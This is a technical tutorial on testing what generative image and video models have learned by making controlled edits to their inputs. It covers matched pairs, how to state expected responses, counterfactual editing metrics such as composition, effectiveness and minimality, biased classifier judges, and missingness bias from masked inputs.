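# Testing what generative image models have learned by perturbing their inputs

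## What a perturbation probe is and what it can show

A perturbation probe is a test of a generative image model, which is a neural network trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. "Pictures" here includes video frames and scientific maps. The tester makes one controlled change to the model's input, generates again, and measures how the output changes. These models can produce convincing shadows, reflections and collisions, and the tester uses the probe to find out whether the output depends on what it should. For example, the tester can check whether a shadow moves when the lamp moves.

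A perturbation probe follows the logic of any controlled experiment. Image models are unusually good subjects because, unlike a patient or a river, they can usually be rerun from exactly the same starting point.

### How image models generate

Most of these models compute an output, G(c, e), from two inputs. The conditioning input, c, is the prompt, image or map that the output should follow. The other input, e, is random noise, which is why one prompt can give many different pictures. A number called the seed fixes e, and once c, e and every other setting are fixed, G gives the same picture each time.

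Treating an image model as a function of its condition and noise is less of a simplification than it looks. *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling* (2021) relies on the noise-outsourcing lemma from probability theory, which guarantees under minimal conditions that some function of the condition and independent noise will reproduce a given conditional distribution. In *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (2025), Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues wrote out such functions for the common families of image model. They also point out that the function is "very non-unique", which matters for a probe.

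When we perturb an input, the change in an individual picture depends partly on how the sampler uses its noise, but the average change in a quantity like brightness depends only on the distribution of outputs for each input. Suppose a sampler outputs a single number, brightness, given by G(c, e) = c + e, where c is the input and e is noise drawn from a bell curve around zero. Moving c from 0 to 1 raises the brightness by 1 at every seed. A second sampler does the same except that it flips the sign of the noise when c is 1, returning 1 − e. Because e and −e are equally likely, both samplers produce the same distribution of outputs for each c. At a fixed seed, though, the second sampler's brightness changes by 1 − 2e, which can be negative. The average change over seeds is 1 for both.

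Diffusion models generate by removing noise in steps. Training takes a clean picture x and mixes it with random noise n:

$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,n, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

As t grows, a_t falls from 1 towards 0, until the mixture is almost entirely noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and c, and in a common version it learns to estimate n. Because x = (x_t − b_t n)/a_t, an estimate of n also gives an estimate of the clean image x, which is why the network is called a denoiser. *Coupled Diffusion-Encoder Models for Reconstruction of Flow Fields* (2026) gives a compact account of this conditional form.

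To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the clean picture, blurrily at first, and the sampler moves a little way towards that estimate. The two repeat this for tens or hundreds of steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which the broad layout comes before the detail. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, the latent image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

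The contents of e depend on the sampler. Some samplers follow a deterministic path from a given starting noise to one picture. Others add fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise leads to a different result each time, as *B-DENSE* (2026) notes. For these samplers, e must include every later draw as well as the starting noise, so fixing the starting noise alone does not fix e. Venkatraman and colleagues count T + 1 picture-sized blocks of noise for T steps.

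A next-frame video predictor takes one frame of a video, sometimes with a few hints about the next frame, and fills in the rest of the next frame. Some predictors use no noise, in which case there is no e. An autoregressive image model treats a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens and generates them one by one, usually left to right and top to bottom (*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, 2026), so e is the series of random draws that pick the tokens.

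### The comparison

The probe compares G(c + d, e) with G(c, e), where c + d is shorthand for c with the edit d applied. If c is a prompt, for example, c + d may be the same prompt with one word swapped. The two generations form a matched pair because they share e and all other settings, and the difference between them is the response. Before running anything, the tester writes down the expected response, which is the one a model with the structure in question should give.

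Suppose a video shows a toy car driving to the right past a still wall, moving 12 pixels between the first frame and the second. A next-frame predictor gets the first frame and a few small patches of the second, enough to determine how far the car has moved. The tester runs the predictor with the original first frame, runs it again with a small red dot painted on the car door at column 40, and subtracts one prediction from the other. If the predictor moves surface detail along with the object, the difference should be close to zero everywhere except for a small spot at column 52. A spot at column 40 would mean that the predictor moved the car but left the dot in place. If there is no spot, the prediction lost the dot, and if the difference spreads over the whole frame, the edit affected much more than the dot.

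*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to extract motion estimates from a predictor that was not trained to produce them.

### Why not judge the pictures, or look inside?

Looking at a model's output, the obvious alternative to a perturbation probe, tests something different. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) scored a set of video models on realism and on physics and found no significant correlation between the two. To measure realism, it had a multimodal language model pick the generated clip from pairs of real and generated ones. OpenAI's Sora did well on realism but showed very limited physical understanding. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), newer models handled flames, sunsets and slowly turning views of a static object, but failed on collisions and irreversible changes. For example,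 a dropped plate could remain intact after impact.

Such tests are good at finding failures. A plate that stays whole when it should shatter is clear evidence that the model has not learned something. A plate that shatters properly is much weaker evidence that it has, since the model may have reproduced a similar example from its training data. A single quality score also combines all parts of a model's response, so it cannot show which part has changed. *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Mu, 2026) makes this criticism of the usual scores for text-to-image models.

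The other alternative is to look at the activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A researcher records them for many inputs, then trains a small classifier or regression to predict some property of the scene from them. If it predicts well, the property is decodable. (The literature calls these classifiers "probes" too, or "linear probes", which is unfortunate.)

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) decoded the strength of gravity from the activations of three open video diffusion models. They rendered 200 simulated videos for each of three scenarios and ran them through the models. A linear regression on the activations for a single compressed frame recovered the strength of gravity with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model. The R² was only 0.07 to 0.12 when the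 regression used the compressed frame itself. So the networks assemble information about gravity that their input hardly contains in readable form.

This does not show whether the output depends on that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between the classifier and the original model a main limitation of the method. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this disconnect on a small scale in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count simple shapes. Then they copied activations from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single shape changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a classifier could not read the count well from those activations. In the final layers, a classifier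 read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations did not change the answer.

The same mismatch appears in video models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that physically possible clips could be told from impossible ones with about 81% accuracy using the activations of WAN-1.3B, where chance is 50%. Decoding worked best at block 22 of 30, but corrupting one block at a time during generation had the largest effects around blocks 3 to 5. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that knocking out features that both the model and a true/false classifier relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the classifier relied on.

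Kneifl and colleagues knew about this gap and also ran an intervention. They chose seeds for which a ball rolled left, kept the seed fixed, and pushed the activations in the direction their regression associated with rolling right. This turned the ball around in all three models, to varying degrees, while pushing the activations leftward never did. Rolling direction was the only property they managed to steer this way. Their comparison condition, which is a perturbation probe in the sense used here, kept the same seed but used a prompt stating that the ball rolls right. That flipped the direction for 30% of the seeds in Wan 2.1, 4% in Open-Sora 2.0 and 1.7% in CogVideoX-1.5. A model's activations can therefore contain a readable signal for direction even when the model barely responds to a prompt that specifies one.

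### Three meanings of "causal"

People who run tests like these often call their results causal. "Causal" can refer to at least three claims, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that this input affects this output. A matched pair establishes this directly because everything except the edit is the same, so any difference between the outputs comes from the edit. One pair is enough if the response exceeds the noise floor, the size of response that appears when nothing meaningful has changed. A response of zero rules out only an effect of this edit on this input at this seed, and other edits may still have an effect.

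*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about language models onto a ladder devised by Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up. Activation classifiers supply evidence of associations. A matched pair can support a counterfactual claim, because the tester can generate the picture that the other prompt would have produced, G(c + d, e). The result holds only for that sampler, as the sign-flipping toy showed.

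A stronger claim is that the map from input to output follows a known relation. For example, doubling the edit might double the response, or a dot anywhere on the car might move by the car's displacement. A probe supports such a claim only over the range it tests. Suppose edits of strength d = 0, 1 and 2 give responses of 0, 1 and 2. These results fit the rule "response = d", but they also fit "response = d + d(d − 1)(d − 2)", which gives 9 at strength 3. Testing more strengths narrows the options, but extending the rule to untested strengths always requires assuming that the model behaves smoothly between and beyond the tested points. Joshi and colleagues apply the same limit to interventions inside a network, which they say support a claim "under tested conditions".

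This is a practical worry too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict trajectories accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. The predicted forces were poor, and the law that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the slice of data used. An input-output map can match Newton's laws very well on one task and fail to match them on a closely related one.

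The strongest claim is that the model represents causes in the world. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms that make it happen. A probe on the inputs measures only G. Two programs could have the same G even if one simulates the car's motion and the other looks up every answer in an enormous table. They would respond identically to every possible edit, so no perturbation probe could tell them apart.

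Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this point with tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A lookup table can predict the board perfectly, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what is inside the network. A simple function must map the activations to a state of the world, and the world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input can do the same. Vafa and colleagues instead test behaviour, by looking at how a model extrapolates from small datasets. They argue that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect what a model does on new data.

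A lookup table covering every street scene with every possible dot would not fit in any computer, so correct responses across a wide range of edits are decent evidence that the model uses something more compact. That could be a law of motion or a collection of local rules, and determining which takes further argument, usually with evidence from inside the network.

### What else could explain a response

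Suppose the spot from the red dot turns up at column 45 instead of 52. The predictor may handle moving surfaces badly, but the edit could also be the problem. Bear and colleagues warn that a mark can be so large that it looks fake, or so small that the model cannot detect it and move it accurately. If the predictor uses noise and the two runs did not share it, part of the difference is ordinary variation between samples. The readout, the measure that turns two outputs into a response, may have picked the brightest pixel of the difference, which belonged to the edge of the car. The expectation may also have been wrong because the car moved only 5 pixels.

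Only one of these five explanations is a finding about the model. The same five are possible in less familiar cases. For example, in *Scale-Aware Adversarial Analysis*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added mass to a map of interstellar gas, and a diffusion model predicted lower density where they had added it.

A shortcut can also produce the expected response. A predictor that carries surface detail along with objects should put the dot at column 52, but so would one that slid the whole frame 12 pixels to the right. Esmati and colleagues cite evaluations in which video models, outside the range of their training data, imitated the nearest training example instead of extrapolating the mechanics. Inside that range, imitation and mechanics can look identical. A second dot, placed on the wall, would at least reveal a sliding frame, because the wall is still and that dot should not move.

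## Stating the expected response before the test

A tester who had not written down column 52 before running the toy-car example could easily explain away a spot at column 45 by supposing that the car was turning or that the paint lagged a little behind the door. Almost any response can be explained afterwards, so the tester has to decide beforehand which responses would count against the model.

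### Direction, size, place and what stays the same

Suppose an image model takes the sun's height above the horizon as an input and draws a 2 m post on flat ground, seen from the side. The length of the shadow in metres should be

$$L = \frac{2}{\tan(\text{sun angle})}$$

This gives 1.15 m with the sun at 60 degrees, 2.00 m at 45 and 3.46 m at 30.

The loosest expectation states only the direction of change, which here is that shadows get longer as the sun gets lower. A model fails this test if its shadows don't change with the sun's height, or if they get shorter as the sun gets lower. A model whose shadows measure 1.15, 1.50 and 1.85 m passes, though its last shadow is barely half as long as it should be. A model that has only learned to put long shadows in evening pictures also passes.

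A model that responds at random also gets the direction of a single pair right half the time. Testing more strengths makes a lucky pass less likely, since five outputs in random order would rise steadily only once in 120 tries. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) used five strengths to test a diffusion model that generates images of stained breast tissue. The test shifted one requested property at a time, such as the size of the cell nuclei, from two standard deviations below its starting value to two above, and kept the noise and the other inputs fixed. The measured shape and colour moved steadily with the request. This is good evidence that the model responds in the right direction, but it does not show that requesting a change of two standard deviations produces a change of that size.

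A test of size needs a number and a tolerance, say 10% either way. The model with the 1.85 m shadow fails it at 45 and 30 degrees. Ratios are often easier to use than lengths. A post's shadow should be three times as long at 30 degrees as at 60, whatever its height. The middle angle matters too, because a model that interpolated in a straight line between the two extremes would match both but give 2.31 m at 45 degrees.

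A test that checks only the direction of a change can miss large errors in its size. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same network to edit brain scans so that the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, grew to a specified volume. "Inversion" runs the model backwards from the scan to noise, then forwards again with the new volume. The other method moves the scan directly towards the new volume. On average, inversion produced 82.1% of the requested increase and the direct method produced 46.8%. Both methods would pass a test that required only an increase, but neither would pass if the increase had to be within 10% of the amount requested.

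An expectation of place specifies where the change should appear. For example, a post's shadow should start at its foot and point away from the sun. Checking this catches a model that darkens the whole ground as the sun sinks, even though that model might pass a test based on total dark area. It does not catch a shadow that starts and points correctly but has the wrong length.

The tester should also list what must stay the same, such as the height of the post. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example from a synthetic dataset in which a lamp and a swinging pendulum determine a shadow. When its image editor ran without a graph of what causes what, moving the lamp still changed the shadow, but it also tended to move the pendulum. The error in the pendulum's angle was 0.183, compared with 0.035 when the editor used the correct graph. A tester who measured only the shadow would have missed this.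 An expectation of no change is weak on its own, because a model that returns its input untouched satisfies it.

### Where the expected response comes from

The source of the expected response is called the reference. The most complete reference is a simulation that the tester can rerun with the same edit, since it gives the whole expected image, including indirect effects that nobody thought to list. It still misses any effects that the simulator leaves out. If the model learned from that same simulator, agreement shows that the model learned the simulator, which may not match nature. In turbulent systems, tiny changes grow quickly, so even two correct simulations may diverge, and only averages over many runs are comparable.

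A closed-form law like the shadow formula is quick and easy to check, but it holds only under its assumptions, which here are flat ground and an upright post. Errors in its inputs also carry over into the expected response. If the tester's estimate of the sun angle is off by one degree, the expected shadow shifts by about 5 cm when the sun is at 60 degrees and 14 cm when it is at 30. A fixed tolerance of 10 cm would therefore more than cover the error at 60 degrees but could reject a correct shadow at 30.

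Human labels are useful where no formula exists, such as for judging whether a face is smiling. Several people can label the same pictures, and their disagreement gives a rough idea of the error in the labels. People can usually see that a shadow has grown, but few could judge by eye whether it should be 3.46 m long.

The last option is to have another algorithm state the expected response. This scales best, but its mistakes are the hardest to see. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), the language model Gemini-3-Pro writes questions for each prompt, and vision-language models use them to score the pictures. Questions about the rule under test carry 12 to 16 points, those about the surrounding context 7 to 9, and those about basic image quality 1 to 3. The questions fix the expected response in advance, but if Gemini gets the rule wrong, the expected response can be wrong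 too.

The choice of expected response sometimes depends on the data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) had the true causal effects for synthetic digits but not for chest X-rays. For the X-rays, it changed a cause, used one trained predictor to estimate an affected variable from the edited image, and used a second to infer the cause from that variable. The inferred value should match the requested one. If it does not, the image model or either predictor may be at fault.

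A reference's errors matter less than whether the model shares them. If a reference misreads one picture in ten at random, a perfect model scores about 90%, and the tester can correct for that by checking the reference on known cases. But if the model makes the same mistakes as the reference, it scores 100% and the test doesn't reveal them. Singhal and Rai faced this risk because a program called CellViT++ had both labeled their model's training data and picked the best of several generated candidates, so they used two other programs, HoVer-Net and StarDist, for independent measurements. A reference can also be open to dispute, as with the gas maps that Zhao and colleagues edited.

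The expected response must also be stated in terms of the quantity the model learned to output. If a model produces maps of the base-10 logarithm of density, doubling the density should add 0.30 to every output value, and a tester who expects the values to double will fail even a perfect model. If the training pipeline rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, doubling the density everywhere should not change the output.

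### When one input has many correct outputs

Suppose a prompt gives the sun's height but not which side it is on. Half of the correct pictures have a shadow to the left of the post and half to the right. A model that samples pictures should draw one or the other. A network trained to minimise squared error, as many denoisers and some video predictors are, should output the average, with a half-dark shadow on each side. That average would be wrong as a finished picture, but it is the correct output for a single denoising step.

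For a sampler, the expectation has to be about how often each outcome appears. Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, work this out for image editing. Their example is a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden, which the editor has to change to a rainy one. Her age and pose should not change. An umbrella might appear, because rain makes people put up umbrellas, but it need not. Their theorem splits the probability of an edited picture i′, given the original i, into three factors:

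$$P(i' \mid i) = \mathbf{1}[\text{edited feature has the requested value}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{unaffected features match}] \times P(\text{affected features} \mid i)$$

Each of the first two factors is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single picture can violate them. The third is a probability, so testing it requires a set of pictures. Pan and Bareinboim point out that many text-guided editors aim for the first two and try to keep everything else fixed, so they never put the umbrella up.

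Even with perfect data, the third factor may have no single correct value. Suppose 10% of women like her hold an umbrella in the sun and 70% in the rain, and nothing else links weather to umbrellas. If she has none in the sunny picture, these percentages don't determine how often she should have one after the weather is edited to rain.

Of 100 such women, 10 would hold umbrellas in the sun and 70 would in the rain. If all 10 who hold umbrellas in the sun would also hold them in the rain, then 60 of the other 90 would hold them in the rain, or 67%. If none of those 10 would, then 70 of the other 90 would, or 78%. Any share between 67% and 78% fits the data, and Pan and Bareinboim accept any estimate within such bounds. With 100 seeds, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so the test can easily reject an editor that always or never adds an umbrella, but not one that adds it in 65%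 of cases.

As the sign-flipping sampler showed, the distribution of outputs does not determine how an edit should change an individual picture. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) shows that the answer becomes unique under an extra condition on the model, a many-dimensional version of requiring that an edit preserve rank order. In one dimension, the longer of two shadows would have to stay the longer one after the edit. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that this condition has to be imposed during training and cannot be added to an ordinary pretrained model afterwards. Testers who state how such a model should change a particular picture are therefore relying on an assumption of their own.

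### Tests that need no physical reference

Some requirements hold regardless of the physics. Researchers in counterfactual image generation, which predicts how a given picture would have looked had some attribute been different, have turned several of these requirements into scores. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, took three from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Let F(x, a, a′) be an editor that takes a picture x with attributes a and returns it with attributes a′, and let d be a distance between pictures.

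Composition requires a null edit, one that requests the attributes the picture already has, to return the original:

$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\; F(x, a, a)\big)$$

Effectiveness requires the edited attribute to take the requested value. A classifier or regression C reads the attribute from the result, and d_C measures the error:

$$\text{effectiveness} = d_C\big(C(F(x, a, a')),\; a'\big)$$

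Reversibility requires that undoing the edit restore the picture:

$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\; F(F(x, a, a'), a', a)\big)$$

Monteiro and colleagues also repeat the null edit, because small errors build up. They prove that the order of edits to separate attributes should not matter, so turning a red 3 into a 7 and then making it blue should give the same picture as making it blue first.

These scores only make sense together. On coloured handwritten digits, an "editor" that returned its input unchanged scored a perfect 0.00 on composition and reversibility, but the classifier found the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another ignored its input and drew a random digit of the requested kind. It scored 97.1% on effectiveness, but its composition error (the average difference in pixel intensity) was 19.0. A real model was also tested, a variational autoencoder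 (VAE), which compresses a picture to a short code and decodes it again. Its composition error was 6.0 after one null edit and 17.4 after ten, when its output showed almost no trace of which digit it had started from.

Each test also has cases where it does not apply. Undoing an edit cannot restore what the edit destroyed. Once an editor has shaved off a beard, for example, the picture no longer shows its shape. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) calls composition "ill-defined" under classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the requested attributes and so alters the picture even when the request matches what is already there. The direct method of Vishnubhatla and colleagues, by contrast, adds up differences between the network's outputs under the new and old attributes. When the attributes are the same, every difference is zero, so even an untrained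 network would pass a null edit.

Reversibility was more informative in that study. Each method enlarged the ventricles and then restored their original volume. The direct method's final scan had an LPIPS distance of 0.047 from the original, and inversion's had a distance of 0.435. LPIPS compares images using the features of a pretrained network. The enlargement alone had moved the typical inverted scan by only 0.149, so trying to undo the edit with inversion took the scan further from the original.

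A more basic limit is that a causal model can meet these three requirements and still be wrong about the world. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites two theorems showing that every causal model meets them and that any other rule all causal models obey follows from them. For example, an editor that drew shadows of length 2 × tan(sun angle) would pass all three tests, even though its shadows would shrink as the sun sinks and real shadows lengthen. Leaving the sun alone would return the original picture, moving it to 30 degrees would put it at 30 degrees, and moving it back would restore the original shadow.

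### Minimality and the benchmark results

The fourth requirement, minimality, is that an edit should change no more than it has to. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, scored it with a measure called counterfactual latent divergence:

$$\text{CLD} = \log\big(w_1\, e^{P(S' \le D)} + w_2\, e^{P(S \ge D)}\big)$$

Here D is the distance between the original and the edited picture, S is the distance from the original to real pictures that share its old attribute value, S′ is the distance from the original to real pictures with the requested value, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A low score means that the edited picture is further from the original than most real pictures with the old value are, but closer than most with the requested value. This is an odd target for a small edit, because an editor that removes a man's beard and changes nothing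 else should produce a picture closer to the original than almost any picture of another person, and the second term penalises that.

Their benchmark compared a VAE, a hierarchical VAE with codes at several levels of detail, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. They tested the models on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and brain scans, and left out reversibility because the edits could not always be undone. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

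| Test | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition after ten null edits, digits (LPIPS, lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.184 |
| Composition after ten null edits, faces | 0.412 | 0.240 | 0.490 |
| Composition after ten null edits, brain scans | 0.384 | 0.156 | 0.323 |
| Effectiveness, changing the digit (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.972 | 0.451 |
| Effectiveness, age of face (F1, higher is better) | 0.350 | 0.654 | 0.413 |
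| Effectiveness, baldness (F1, higher is better) | 0.412 | 0.611 | 0.492 |
| Effectiveness, ventricle volume (error, lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Minimality, digits (CLD, lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.286 |
| Minimality, brain scans (CLD, lower is better) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The hierarchical VAE won most comparisons, often by a wide margin. Minimality barely separated the models, even where their other scores were far apart.

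Diffusion models have since improved on some of these numbers. After one null edit on faces, *Causal-Adapter* had a composition error of 0.017, compared with 0.122 for the hierarchical VAE. Its effectiveness was higher for beards but lower for age and baldness. Its minimality score on faces, 0.310, was slightly worse than those of all three older models.

Newer studies often measure side effects attribute by attribute, which is easier to interpret than a single divergence. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) changed the direction from which an X-ray was taken and checked whether classifiers still recovered the patient's sex. A hierarchical VAE produced the requested view 97.6% of the time, but classifiers recovered the patient's sex in only 73.4% of cases. For their own model, the figures were 99.6% and 94.8%.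 *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) found that, for four brain regions, every model tested had larger errors on attributes that should have stayed the same than on the edited attribute.

### The classifier as judge

All of these effectiveness scores depend on a classifier or regression model, usually trained on the same kind of data as the generator. To measure how much this can matter, Monteiro and colleagues built a set of digits in which colour almost determined the digit, so that a classifier could learn to rely on colour instead of shape. If an editor correctly turns a 3 into a 7 and keeps its colour, such a classifier may still label it a 3, while an editor that wrongly changes the colour as well gets a perfect score.

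They then scored the same VAE with two classifiers. The one trained on digits in random colours found the requested digit in 97.1% of the VAE's edits, while the one trained on the biased set found it in 53.8%. Monteiro and colleagues find it reassuring that the models' ranks moved by less than one place on average, but that seems too optimistic for this dataset. The average ranks of the six models ran from 2.25 to 5.5 with the fair classifier but all fell between 3 and 4 with the biased one, which put the model that had clearly been the worst level with three others.

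The classifier used to score images can be inaccurate even without a planted bias. Melistas and colleagues tried two baldness classifiers, and the better one reached an F1 of only 0.721 on real photographs, compared with 0.987 for gender. Vishnubhatla and colleagues later scored a VAE on the same face dataset and reported 0.004 for baldness, compared with 0.412 in Melistas and colleagues' results. The classifier or the VAE's training could explain the difference, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

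Using the same classifier to train and score a model makes the score less reliable. On the face data, the hierarchical VAE did not make the requested changes until Melistas and colleagues fine-tuned it against classifiers, so they used different classifiers for scoring. This removes the most direct way to inflate the score, but both sets of classifiers were trained on the same photographs. *Causal-Adapter* describes "classifier-biased artifacts" in the fine-tuned model's faces.

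Resampling the judge's training data can remove a known bias if the data contain enough exceptions. When 1% of the digits had random colours, Monteiro and colleagues resampled the set to break the link between digit and colour, which raised the judge's accuracy on fair test digits from 90.7% to 96.7%. Without those exceptions there was little to resample, and the VAE that should have scored 97.1% still scored only 57.1%.

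## Choosing an edit the model can be fairly tested on

A video predictor might mishandle a magenta square pasted on a car door because it predicts motion badly, or because its training videos contained no magenta squares. The tester needs an edit that makes the second explanation unlikely.

### Which input to change, and how much of it

The tester should edit the input that carries the quantity in the expected response, which for a text-to-image model is usually the prompt. Prompt edits are easy to make, and swapping "noon" for "sunset" gives an ordinary caption, but nobody can write a caption that lowers the sun by exactly five degrees. Editing an image or a map gives exact control over size and place, but can easily produce something that no camera or telescope would record. Changing the noise is safe if the new noise comes from the same normal distribution, but the change rarely corresponds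 to anything with a name, so it is hard to state an expected response.

Some models receive the same fact through two inputs. If the prompt includes "lamp on the left" and the conditioning image also shows it there, moving the lamp only in the image makes the two inputs contradict each other. The output then shows which input takes priority, but gives little evidence about how shadows depend on lamps. To test that, the edit has to change both inputs together.

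The tester can scale a quantity across an image or change one place in it. Making a 256 × 256 map 10% denser changes 65,536 pixels, so even a weak response adds up to a measurable total. Scaling suits expectations about size, but it can't test location, and it also shifts overall quantities such as the total mass. Adding a 5 × 5 dot changes only 25 pixels and leaves the rest of the picture for comparison, which suits questions about where something goes. However, the response is smaller, and the dot's outline may be sharper than anything else in the picture.

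Preprocessing can spread a local edit over the whole image. Suppose a pipeline rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, and the tester sets one pixel to 2 in a map that already runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling then halves every other value, so the edit also dims the rest of the map. The tester can avoid this by applying the original map's rescaling to both versions, but then the model receives a 2 when its training inputs never exceeded 1. In this pipeline, the edited pixel must therefore be no brighter than the original map's brightest pixel.

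### What blank patches did to image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into the problem of unfamiliar inputs early. To find out which parts of a picture a classifier relies on, they would blank out a region and see whether the prediction changed. But the classifier also processes the blank, which may be unfamiliar to it, so the prediction could change because of the blank itself and not because of what it covered.

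Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new copies trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points lost, at least for a network that is free to learn new cues.

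In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), blacking out random patches of the photographs also shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Jain and colleagues called this shift missingness bias. They found much less of it in a vision transformer, because they could leave patches out of its input instead of blacking them out.

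A model's response to a strange input may not reflect anything it learned, even though the edit did cause the response. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. A tester then replaces the word with a special "mask" token that never occurred in that training. The data taught the model nothing about how to judge this token, so its output depends largely on the random seed and the designer's choices. The argument applies equally to image generators, since a perturbation probe is meant to find out what the model learned in training.

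The direct remedy is to train on altered inputs. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy on inputs with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points. But a tester usually wants to know about a model that already exists, and retraining produces a different one. The retrained model's accuracy can also depend on how the removed pixels are arranged. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. It reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed a single block.

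Work from 2026 has looked for cheaper corrections. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after the edits:

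$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here p_k is the share of unedited images that the classifier puts in class k, and q_k is the share of edited ones. If the classifier labels half of the unedited scans "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the shares don't change, the bias is 0. To apply this measure to an image generator, a tester could, for example, count the cars in its outputs before and after edits that should not affect the number of cars.

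Sridhar and colleagues then correct the classifier's output scores with a fitted linear map, which often reduced the bias more than retraining did. The same correction is hard to apply to a generator. For a classifier with two classes, the map is a 2 × 2 matrix, but a 256 × 256 colour picture contains 196,608 numbers, so the matrix would have almost 39 billion entries. The corrected output would also reflect both the model and the correction, rather than the model alone.

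### Making the edit look ordinary

For a generator, changing the edit is usually more practical than changing the model. One option is to fill the edited region with plausible content from an inpainting model, which completes missing parts of pictures. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical uses, such as replacing lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

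The quality of the fill varies a great deal between methods. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,000 edited versions using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a pretrained classifier. Lower scores are better. Flat colour scored 30.5 and an inpainter called LaMa scored 6.7. DeepFill, an older inpainter, did worse than flat colour, scoring 56.5.

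A realistic fill can also undo the edit. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips but left traces of their edges, LaMa used the traces to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by a few pixels fixed this. FID would not have detected the problem, because a picture with its original contents restored looks very realistic.

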